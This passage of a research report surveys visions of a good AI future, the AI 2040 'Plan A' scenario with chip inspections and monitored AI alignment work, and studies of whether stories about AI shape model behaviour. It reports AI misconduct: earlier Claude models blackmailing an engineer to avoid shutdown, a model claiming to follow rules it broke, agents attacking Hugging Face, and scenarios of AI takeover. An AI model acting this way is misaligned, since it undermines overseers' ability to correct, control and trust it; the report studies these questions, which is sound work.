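In this cluster, AI systems become able to take everything, and humanity makes a deal with them. People keep a limited part of the universe and live well there, while the AI systems use the rest. The AI systems would need a reason to offer this deal and keep it. For example, humans might still control whether an AI system is released, or the AI might keep its word to earn a good reputation with other civilisations.

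Norman argues that people have little reason to believe an AI system's promises if they can't read its mind. If they can read it well enough to be sure, they could probably build an aligned system instead. A superintelligence might also have no need to negotiate, in which case humans would only be accepting whatever it offered.

MacAskill described a smaller and earlier bargain to Wiblin. In his example, an AI system has a 50% chance of taking over the world economy, which he values very roughly at a quadrillion dollars. If the system values every dollar equally, it won't give up the attempt for less than $500 trillion. But if its developers have trained it to avoid risk, it may accept a far smaller guaranteed sum, just as most people would prefer a guaranteed million dollars to an even chance of two million or nothing.

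The AI system would still have to believe the offer, but it can't easily tell a real offer from a test, and it can't sue a company that breaks a promise. MacAskill suggests that independent non-profit institutions could back the promises, and that companies could reserve certain phrases for honest statements. The main advantage of such a deal over a settlement with a superintelligence is that it would be made while people still had something to bargain with.

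#### Extrapolated preferences

In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the centralised version of this idea, one system would work out the considered wishes of all humanity. In a decentralised version, each person would have an AI agent that works out that person's considered wishes. The agents would then bargain with one another or take part in a simulated democratic debate.

Both versions assume that AI can discover people's preferences without changing them. An agent that advises someone every day will probably influence what they want, and nobody could supervise billions of private agents closely. Norman also thinks the decentralised version would miss moral errors that everyone shares, because each agent would represent the same mistake. Central extrapolation might correct a shared error, but people would have no reliable way to check that it had.

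### Destinations and generators

Some of these visions describe a destination, an end state for the world to reach. Others, like coherent extrapolated volition, are generators, which specify only a process. A bargain with AI successors is a destination, since it settles who gets what. Exit rights, waypoints and cooperation through abundance are generators. Norman thinks the two kinds differ most in how their supporters regard permanent choices. People who favour a destination may be willing to rule out other futures to secure it, whereas for people who favour a generator, ruling out other futures is the failure they most want to avoid.

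MacAskill's argument against utopias is an argument for generators, and Goldstein and Salib also think that choosing good institutions may be more important than imagining the best end state. A generator is more useful than a destination to anyone designing institutions, because people can write down a decision process and try it. But it is harder to tell when a generator has failed. People aiming for a destination can see that they haven't reached it, while a decision process can drift for decades even if everyone follows the rules.

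People who prefer different visions may disagree less about values than it appears. Two people may hope for the same free and varied society, but one may accept concentrated power because they think a small group could soon kill millions with a biological weapon, while the other rejects it because they mainly fear a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill favours spreading power, but he told Wiblin that wanting to concentrate it during a dangerous period is "not an insane view". Norman adds that people also disagree about whether attack or defence will be easier, and whether there are moral truths that a capable enough reasoner could discover. Evidence could help answer the first question, and studying it might resolve more than another debate about which future sounds best.

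### The missing route

Norman thinks most visions skip the transition because it is so hard to reason about. He wants researchers to take one vision at a time and work out who would have to act, through which institutions and in what order. An organiser similarly complained in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests remain protected. To the organiser, the best available plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

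Norman prefers liberal pluralism, with defensive technology like Buterin's helping to bring it about. He acknowledges that many communities can stay independent only if they all have access to powerful AI, and that wide access makes misuse easier. He also acknowledges that if AI begins to automate AI research before the defences are ready, one group could pull ahead and the balance of power could collapse.

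He recommends building tools that help people reason, forecast and negotiate, because nearly every vision needs them. This is sensible advice for people who can't agree on a vision, but software that helps governments reach a treaty could also help conspirators plan a coup.

MacAskill doesn't give a complete route to viatopia either. His most concrete suggestion is that several democracies should develop superintelligence together. Any one of them might become authoritarian, but they are unlikely to all do so. He also thinks countries that wrote an AI constitution jointly would be less likely to make the system loyal to one leader. He offers this mainly as a safer alternative to a US-only project. The coalition would still need a treaty, a budget, and a reason for the United States to share its lead.

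## AI 2040: Plan A, a detailed recommended path, July 2026

In July 2026, a month after Norman asked for visions with a worked-out route, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published one, *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would have. More than a dozen supplements cover topics including how to inspect a data centre, how fast the economy could grow and who should own other galaxies.

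### A recommendation with one unrealistic rule

The same group's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A describes what the group thinks governments should do instead, though its members don't expect this to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance. Even if governments followed it, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse.

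Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed *Deep Utopia*, wrote some of the text. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that the writers decided the American government would make only good choices. Everyone else in the story behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America whenever they would benefit. So if China could gain by hiding some of its chips, the writers have to assume that it hides them.

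The rule looks like an answer to Kokotajlo's own complaint about the 2022 worldbuilding contest, that entrants could rely on luck instead of good decisions. In Plan A, most of the good fortune comes from how one government behaves, which readers can see and judge for likelihood. But the story also relies on some luck about AI itself, because systems about as capable as the best human experts have to be controllable and able to solve alignment within a few years.

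### From a deal to superintelligence

The story begins with several AI scares in the late 2020s and a 2028 presidential election that is mostly about AI. The American government proposes joint rules with China because, if it slowed down alone, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. China has its own fears about AI. It is also losing the race, and the team reasons that an enforced tie would be better for it than a likely defeat.

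The United States and China don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. It starts with chips, because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Nearly all of these are in the two countries or in places that depend heavily on one of them, such as Taiwan. The two governments tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.

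The two governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of a small city, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. The governments trace many of the others through sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that the missing 1.5% are running a secret military project.

The located chips go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and the other countries can see what those companies are doing.

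Companies also have to publish how they train their models, a requirement the team calls total research transparency. Customers' conversations and the finished models stay private. Publication lets outsiders look for dangerous practices and other companies catch up. It also makes research on better algorithms less profitable, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls a benefit because nobody can take back an algorithm once people know it.

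In the early 2030s AI starts to advance again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Private companies still build the models and sell them worldwide. Other countries join in exchange for data centres and a share of the wealth, but they have little say over the rules. In the mid-2030s everyone stops advancing AI at the level of the best human experts.

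Millions or even billions of these systems then work on alignment. People don't fully trust them yet, so the systems work inside heavily guarded data centres where humans and other AI systems monitor them. Their first job is to help make systems that people can trust with the rest of the research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, which would amount to 100 billion years of research in one year. But each would do only 100 years of thinking in that time, so work on a problem where every step depends on the one before would move much more slowly than the total implies.

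The team guesses that governments could be confident enough in about 2040 to hand some final powers to AI. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says the last step is quick only to keep the narrative moving, and that the AI systems could wait until 2100 if they needed to.

The team thinks waiting that long before the handover would be unsafe because the agreement would probably break down first. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The secret project with 1.5% of the chips would eventually become decisive, though it would need more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors can't find everyone who might be training one.

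### Forecasters, dividends and a veto

Much of what happens during the 2030s depends on voters and politicians accepting drastic changes. AI 2040: Plan A explains their acceptance through AI forecasting. Citizens, journalists and officials ask AI advisers what a policy would do, and come to trust the answers enough to act on them. The advisers can earn trust with forecasts about next month's prices, which anyone can check a month later, but the largest decisions in the story depend on warnings about what will happen in 20 years, which can't be checked soon enough to earn it. The advisers are also related to the AI systems that people are keeping under control, which is another reason to be wary of them.

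Expert-level AI soon takes most office jobs, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans are in paid work. A citizen's dividend replaces lost wages. It begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. These figures take into account an extreme fall in the price of most goods. Altman's national fund, by comparison, would have paid $13,500 after a decade.

Tradable permits for using computing power fund the dividend, which rises with the production of computing power. The first payment of $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion, more than the federal government spent in 2025. Two years later the payment is 64 times as high, but governments in the scenario limit economic growth to one doubling a year, so the economy could at most quadruple in that time. The rest of the increase would have to come from the dividend taking a much larger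 share of output, or from the way the team converts computing power into dollars.

In Plan A, governments limit growth because small differences in growth rates would become dangerous. Alexander supposes that the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start out equal, the American economy multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese economy by 2, so the American economy is 1.25 times as large after one year and about 9 times as large after ten. America could then easily crush China. At ordinary rates, a country that grows by 3% a year ends a decade only about 10% larger than one that starts out equal and grows by 2%.

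The agreement therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the countries monitor. Inspectors there also look for people misusing new technology, for instance by turning cancer research into a biological weapon. Alexander notes that the zones also keep 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

In the 2040 handover, AI takes charge of what the team calls the sovereignty layer of government, while humans keep the policy layer. The American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions, but if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. This division of powers is unusually specific, and it gives AI a veto over the people who command armies. The team doesn't describe how anyone could overrule that veto, because it assumes researchers have already shown that the AI is fully aligned.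 *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, observes that the team makes the handover sound as if it will go well but carefully avoids saying that it would be wise.

In an epilogue about space, everyone on Earth gets a claim to part of the reachable universe, which they can sell, and the rules forbid slavery and torture. Mako Yass had proposed equal shares of the same resources in the 2022 contest. The team kept the epilogue out of the main story because they feared policymakers would find it too weird. One participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of the main story was still too strange to persuade policymakers.

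### Which questions it answers

Plan A answers two of the four questions at the start of this report more fully than any earlier vision: which institutions a good future has and how the world gets there. It explains who inspects a chip factory, what happens to a chip afterwards and why a government might try to hide one. It leaves one large gap at the beginning of the path, which is how the United States comes to choose it.

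The team is clear that people would be rich but vague about almost every other part of how they would live. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that people would feel incredibly wealthy and live in new apartments built by robots. He expected political parties and ideologies to change beyond recognition, but said the social effects were hard to predict. The team leaves open Bostrom's question of what people would do all day when 92% of them have no job.

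National regulators and the two main governments make the decisions until 2040, and the plan for what happens after that assumes the AI is trustworthy. The plan also has little on what humans owe AI systems, the subject on which MacAskill had found nothing. It includes an offer to trade with misaligned systems that cooperate. When a reader asked why aligned systems got nothing, a team member replied that they should get rewards too, and that working out how would need more research.

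### Would the governments agree?

One reader who admired the scenario told the AI Futures Project that it seemed to assume political leaders would adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader argued that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects and so wouldn't think of dealing with them together. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires.

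The team admits that it stipulated this change. Kokotajlo thinks it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. Alexander adds that governments make large changes in a crisis, using whatever plan is ready. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, points to the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020, which hardly anyone would have thought possible that January. Those measures show how fast governments can act on their own territory, but they are weaker evidence about whether two rivals would let each other's inspectors into their most valuable buildings.

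The same reader asked why an American government so alarmed would leave AI to private companies. The government has legal powers to direct companies in an emergency, and a candidate who promised to take them over would have a simpler message than one who promised a treaty. On this view the team faces a dilemma, because leaders who believe in superintelligence will want to own it, and leaders who don't will have no reason to make a deal with China.

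Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nearly the opposite accusation, that Plan A amounts to nationalisation in practice. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that companies stay private and that presidents would find it harder to bully them, because the public could see the evidence behind each decision. This defends the plan's design but doesn't explain why a frightened government would choose it over a takeover.

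Plan A is meant to show China behaving realistically, but critics have questioned whether China would agree to the deal. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the team distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and the companies, but treats China as one actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich could leave Xi Jinping and his circle with less power over them. Someone replied that those leaders would be in far more danger if the United States built superintelligence first. Other critics whom Mowshowitz quotes doubt that China would accept any deal that preserved America's lead, or that America would accept a deal without that condition.

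*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a different omission. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes about which research to ban, even though each country could cripple the other's economy more or less at will. Two governments that had spent months negotiating chip inspections would surely ask about this. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan as the best anyone has published but argues that its weakest point is the conduct of the people who run it, which no monitoring equipment can check.

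### If the deal collapses

The plan stops AI from improving quickly while companies go on building data centres. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this could make things worse. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of computing power to dry wood that a spark could ignite.

His calculation uses the team's own estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. Computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033, or two factors of ten, so an explosion that began then would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. It grows another hundredfold by 2040, which makes the speed-up about 600 times. If the explosion would have taken a year without the deal, it would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, too little time for anyone to react.

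The team anticipated this problem and proposes making progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the countries would destroy the data centres built since it began. That would return the world roughly to where it was before the deal, in a race no faster than it would have been without the deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches that the rival country controls.

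For that to work, the destruction has to be quick and nearly complete. By the mid-2030s most Americans live on a dividend paid for by computing power, so a president who triggered the switches, or provoked China into doing so, would cut off nearly every voter's income. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to keep the deal, but each might also doubt that the other would carry out its threat, and a government that doubted it might take more risks.

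Friedman reports that the team estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, roughly the time it needs to last. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe is consistent with this only if most breakdowns do limited harm, which depends heavily on the kill switches.

Building fewer data centres would reduce the danger that Davidson describes, but it would help the secret project, because 1.5% of the world's chips remains a serious threat if everyone stops building. If the monitored computers multiply by a hundred while the hidden ones don't, the hidden ones soon pose little threat.

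### Too slow or too fast

Some critics think even this much caution is excessive. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned in 2023 that would have made the AI of 2026 safer. He believes companies have good commercial reasons to make AI controllable and that safety has improved along with capability. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the plan moves quickly to AI that matches top experts and pauses there rather than at today's level, so researchers would study systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

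That also reduces what people lose by waiting. The ten-year delay applies to superintelligence, while expert-level AI arrives in the mid-2030s and starts curing diseases then. Alexander argues that Plan A would bring double- or triple-digit growth and a cure for cancer by 2035, which is more than most enthusiasts for fast progress expect. His comparison holds only if AI is as powerful as the team believes. If it is an ordinary technology that spreads over decades, the controls would be a large burden with little benefit.

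Krier doubts the economics because he thinks the team moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that companies can legally and reliably use in place of almost all workers. The team replies that he doesn't address the detailed arguments it published. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth wouldn't change the recommendations much. He is probably right about inspecting chips, but the dividend needs the projected growth to fund it.

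Buterin, who has argued for defensive technology for years, told both sides that their real disagreement was about how capable AI will become, and that he didn't know who was right. He suggested that they agree in advance on events that would settle it, such as unemployment above 25%, and accept a slowdown if enough of them happened. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would keep such a promise, since people have passed earlier warning signs with little thought.

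Others think Plan A doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of MIRI called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted it would work. He thinks humans and AI systems working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He hopes the attempt would frighten leaders into stopping completely. The scenario includes this option as Plan S. The team takes it seriously but recommends against it, because a shutdown would be hard to agree on and harder to maintain for decades.

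A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a way to make the agreement last. If governments destroyed the chip factories and the machines that equip them, anyone who broke the agreement would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another. A member of the team conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but the worry was again a secret project. With 100,000 hidden chips in a world that had given up advanced computing, a government could spend a decade improving its algorithms and come close to superintelligence while everyone else was still negotiating. The commenter replied that a country without robots or new chips couldn't do much with its discovery before others noticed and bombed it, but neither could prove the other wrong.

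### Scenarios as a test of policy

Krier also dislikes policy fiction as a format, because a writer can choose assumptions that make the preferred policy win. He argues that a long story also mixes what is true, what is likely and what would be good, and that enough detail can make all of it seem coherent. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve drafts of Plan A, similarly found it hard to tell which parts readers should aim for and which were there for realism.

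The team accepts that the format blurs these things, and it wrote a supplement to clarify its assumptions. But it denies that a favourable scenario is easy to write. While working on Plan A, its members often had ideas that seemed good on their own but contradicted another part of the story, so they had to choose. An ordinary policy paper can recommend transparency in one chapter and secrecy in another, but a scenario in which a particular company publishes its methods in 2031 has to account for what readers do with them in 2032.

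A scenario can therefore show that a policy's parts don't fit together, but not that anyone would adopt the policy. Its writers may also not imagine the failure that would actually happen, though the detail they provide lets other people find failures they missed. Davidson, for example, needed the team's figures to calculate how fast an explosion would be.

The commenter who wanted to destroy the chip factories tested the plan by writing another story. In it, an Indian company announces a training method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Academics write to the American regulator to say that the model also seems smarter. But that agency has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that a floating data centre is harming fish. By the time the agency raises this with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied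 the method, and everyone lets the matter drop. A month later there are signs that the new models may be more inclined to scheme against their makers. Another commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, because publishing the research wouldn't be enough.

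## Evidence on whether hopeful visions persuade people or influence AI systems

Krier objected that enough detail can make almost any policy look coherent. Supporters of positive visions hope a vivid picture of a good future will reach people whom warnings have not moved. Researchers could test this directly, but so far nearly all the evidence comes from studies of other subjects, such as health campaigns. They have done more to test a similar idea on AI systems that learn from what people write about AI.

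### Fear of loss and fear without a goal

The case for warnings relies on loss aversion. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. They argued that losing an amount hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. If a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, someone who could lose $100 on a coin toss will accept the bet only if they could win about $200. By this reasoning, a campaign about AI should concentrate on what people could lose.

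Advocates of positive visions think fear without a goal paralyses people. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes makes this argument about climate change, where he thinks constant talk of apocalypse has contributed to a stalemate. He argues that frightened people who see nothing to aim for start to feel guilty, deny the problem or stop paying attention. Both sides could be right, since a warning might have a strong effect at first but lose most of it after many repetitions.

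Loss aversion is also an unreliable guide to how people respond to AI. Kahneman and Tversky asked people about hypothetical gambles with stated odds, where each person chose for themselves and could easily picture the result. Nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe from AI, the outcome may be decades away, and it would affect everyone. Human extinction is hard to imagine as a larger version of losing $100. Ordinary citizens also can't accept or refuse the gamble, so even those who feel the possible loss strongly may do nothing about it.

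A hopeful vision can give people something to fear losing, because what counts as a loss depends on what they expect. A patient who has read that AI could cure their disease within ten years may experience a delay as a loss, even though the cure doesn't exist yet.

### What experiments on people have found

Psychologists have for decades studied fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people by describing what will happen to them if they don't follow a recommendation. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. They measured how closely people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour matched the recommendation. People who saw a fear appeal scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who saw a less frightening message or none. This means a typical person who saw the fear appeal would score higher than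 about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

This is evidence against the claim that fear generally paralyses people. But the effect was larger when a message also told people that they could do what it recommended and that doing so would help. Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication*, considered only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and that measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when that confidence was high. A smoker warned about lung cancer can call a helpline, but warnings that superintelligence may kill everyone usually come with no comparable instruction.

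These studies suggest that a warning about AI probably needs to come with a remedy, which isn't the same as a utopia. Plan A's chip inspections would give a frightened reader something to support. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" describes a wonderful life but gives the reader little to act on.

Health researchers have also compared hopeful and alarming versions of the same advice. For preventive steps such as quitting smoking or taking up exercise, messages about the benefits of acting tend to work better than messages about the harms of not acting. This favours hope, but people who take these steps benefit personally from something they can do alone, while a voter who supports an AI treaty has only a tiny influence on whether anyone gets the future it promises.

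Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, distinguished three effects that a utopian picture of a whole society could have. It could motivate people to change their own society, give them a standard for criticising it, or compensate them with a pleasant escape. The last effect should worry advocates of hopeful visions, because a reader who enjoys the escape may feel less need to act.

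In their first study, people with a stronger tendency towards utopian thinking also reported more of all three effects. That is only a correlation, and dissatisfied people may both imagine utopias and want change. In the next study, an experiment, Fernando and colleagues prompted participants to think about an ideal society, and those participants expressed stronger intentions to criticise and change their own society. Evidence from a third study suggested that the reason was mental contrasting, in which people imagine the ideal and then compare the present with it.

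If visions work through mental contrasting, they should work better when they keep referring back to the present. That would favour visions that explain how society gets there over those that begin after the hard decisions have been made. But Fernando and colleagues measured people's intentions, and people often intend more than they do. Imagining one's own ideal society is also easier to enjoy than reading about a stranger's, as Karnofsky found when he asked several hundred people to rate utopias and none scored well.

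A feared society might motivate people in the same way as a hoped-for one. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* describes dystopia as the worst possible condition, which people try to avoid just as they may strive towards a utopia. On this account, warnings and hopeful visions both give people another society to compare with their own, but the theory doesn't predict which will motivate them more.

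How personal a story feels may matter as much as whether it is hopeful. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under a different policy future. The system supplied concrete details, and participants supplied most of the emotion and the first-person point of view. Writing the story made distant risks feel closer, even to people who disliked AI.

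The effect on political opinions depended heavily on the subject. Participants' attitudes toward protecting satellites from cyberattack moved by 0.54 standard deviations compared with people who read a short description, and by 0.67 compared with people who wrote about something unrelated. For science funding, the figures were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects differed possibly because people already have opinions about science funding but have rarely thought about satellites. If so, stories about AI may have had more influence a few years ago than they do now. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't compare hopeful stories with alarming ones.

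### What the public hopes for

Surveys of public opinion on AI mostly measure how people feel about it. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Advocates of positive visions take this as a sign that the public has a less clear picture of AI's benefits than of its dangers.

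The same numbers can be read more optimistically, because 58% were at least as excited as they were concerned. Pew ran the survey more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed since. The survey question also doesn't show what people are excited about. Someone who hopes for a better cancer drug and someone who hopes never to work again could give the same answer, though they would want very different institutions.

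### An experiment that would settle more

No published experiment seems to have given some people a hopeful account of advanced AI, given others an alarming one, and compared what they did afterwards. A useful version would assign adults at random to read one of five texts of similar length:

- a warning about advanced AI
- a description of a good future with it
- the same warning, followed by a concrete proposal such as chip inspections
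- the same good future, followed by the same proposal
- a neutral article about how AI works

Without the last two combinations, a hopeful text with a plan might outperform a warning without one, and nobody could tell whether the hope or the plan made the difference. Each group would also need several texts, since a single well-written story could outperform a single dull warning for reasons unrelated to hope.

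Researchers should ask separately whether readers want stricter safety rules and whether they want AI to arrive sooner. A hopeful essay could inspire people and still work against safety by making them impatient for the benefits. Researchers could also measure behaviour, for instance by letting participants donate part of their payment or write to a politician, and contact them again a month later.

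The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 190 people in each. For a difference of 0.1, they need almost 1,600 in each, or about 8,000 across the five groups. Even an experiment of that size would only measure how the general public reacts. MacAskill's example of influential speculation, the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, involved a small number of researchers, and an opinion poll would include very few such people.

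### Stories as training data

Large language models learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and their developers then train them to behave as helpful assistants. Much of what people have written about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. A model acting as an AI assistant might therefore predict that such an assistant behaves this way, and do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, writing about dangerous AI adds slightly to the danger, which writing about trustworthy AI helps to reduce.

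Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. These added documents showed AI systems misbehaving in one version's training data and behaving well in the other's.

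They then gave the models 4,174 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Dilemmas covered by the added documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
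| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Examples of AI behaving well had a far larger effect than examples of it misbehaving. About five billion extra tokens on misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the dilemmas they covered and had no effect on the others. After the researchers trained all four models to act as assistants, the one with the extra bad examples did better than the ordinary model. These results give people who warn about AI little reason to stop. The good examples still helped after the assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

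The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed neutral as well as frightening discussion of AI, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm comes from warnings.

Tice and colleagues also found that adding the good examples in only the last 1% of the initial training achieved most of the benefit, so a company could try this on a model it already has. The added documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. The study's main weakness is that it tested models by having them choose the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

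### Do the effects survive further training?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. Using the same invented documents, researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 good examples, another 230,000 bad ones, and a third none. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice dilemmas like those in the earlier study, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In ordinary chat, good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and the model trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human welfare. When the models carried out tasks such as coding, the average differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that training on any text about AI misconduct may make the subject more salient to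 a model and so make good behaviour easier for it to learn.

Anthropic had more success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a model could try to avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Earlier Claude models had sometimes done so. After the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

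Those stories describe the AI character's reasons and inner life as well as its actions, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details matter or whether a kind and ethical AI character is enough. Their other experiments suggest that the reasons matter. Training on examples in which an assistant avoided misconduct reduced the overall misconduct rate from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also reasoned about ethics reduced the rate to about 3%.

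The two companies may have got different results because their later training differed. Anthropic found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through further training, but this training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's further training rewarded correct answers and did not include safety. The benefits of good examples may last only when the rest of the training supports them.

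In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that later training can easily undo the effect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning crews fairly. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the practice decisions favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter and claimed to follow it.

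This result is evidence against the hope that stories alone can make AI safe. Companies train their models on so many tasks that some will probably reward the wrong thing by accident. But the dispatcher world is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once.

Models may also pick up habits from stories that contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on very short stories about human characters with an unusual trait. In one set of stories, people in a helping role start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something. The researchers tested whether the AI assistant did the same in ordinary conversation, and found that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. A model could therefore have learned blackmail from fiction about an employee who fears being fired, so removing every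 story about evil robots from its training text might not help.

### Should people who write about AI worry?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and Plan A, has often been told that its warnings could cause the disaster they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it gives several reasons for continuing to issue them.

The team's main reason is that later training shapes a model's behaviour much more than the text it first learned from. Claude behaves like a helpful assistant, not like the Terminator, and it seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which few fictional robots do. The team expects later training to matter even more as companies spend more on it. It also points to an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks. The model cheated more, but even simple further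 training removed most of the effect.

OpenAI's results and those of Baines and colleagues fit this argument well. Anthropic's blackmail research fits it less well, because Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved where their safety training had a gap, and fell back on what they had learned from earlier text. One reader of the post had already raised the possibility that a model in an unfamiliar situation will act like a character it learned from earlier text. Developers have the fewest realistic examples of the situations people worry about most, such as a superintelligence that could take over.

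The AI Futures Project adds that anything it writes is a tiny share of the text AI models train on. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents for a single model, roughly as much text as 40,000 novels, so one blog essay can hardly matter. If the effect proved serious, AI companies could filter their training data, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger. And if bad stories make AI worse, a million good ones should make it better, so people who believe in the problem already have a remedy. The team hopes AI safety never depends on such measures, because a developer who relies on background text to make a superintelligence safe has already failed.

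Some people have taken up the suggestion about good stories. Aaron Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, is named after the idea that a story can help make itself true. *Silicon Morality Plays* presents 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell well-known plots, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who never turns evil. One of the people who wrote the AI Futures Project's post connected the project to that post in a grant announcement, quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*. The $5,000 grant covered only a small part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens of stories, Silverbook says in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*.

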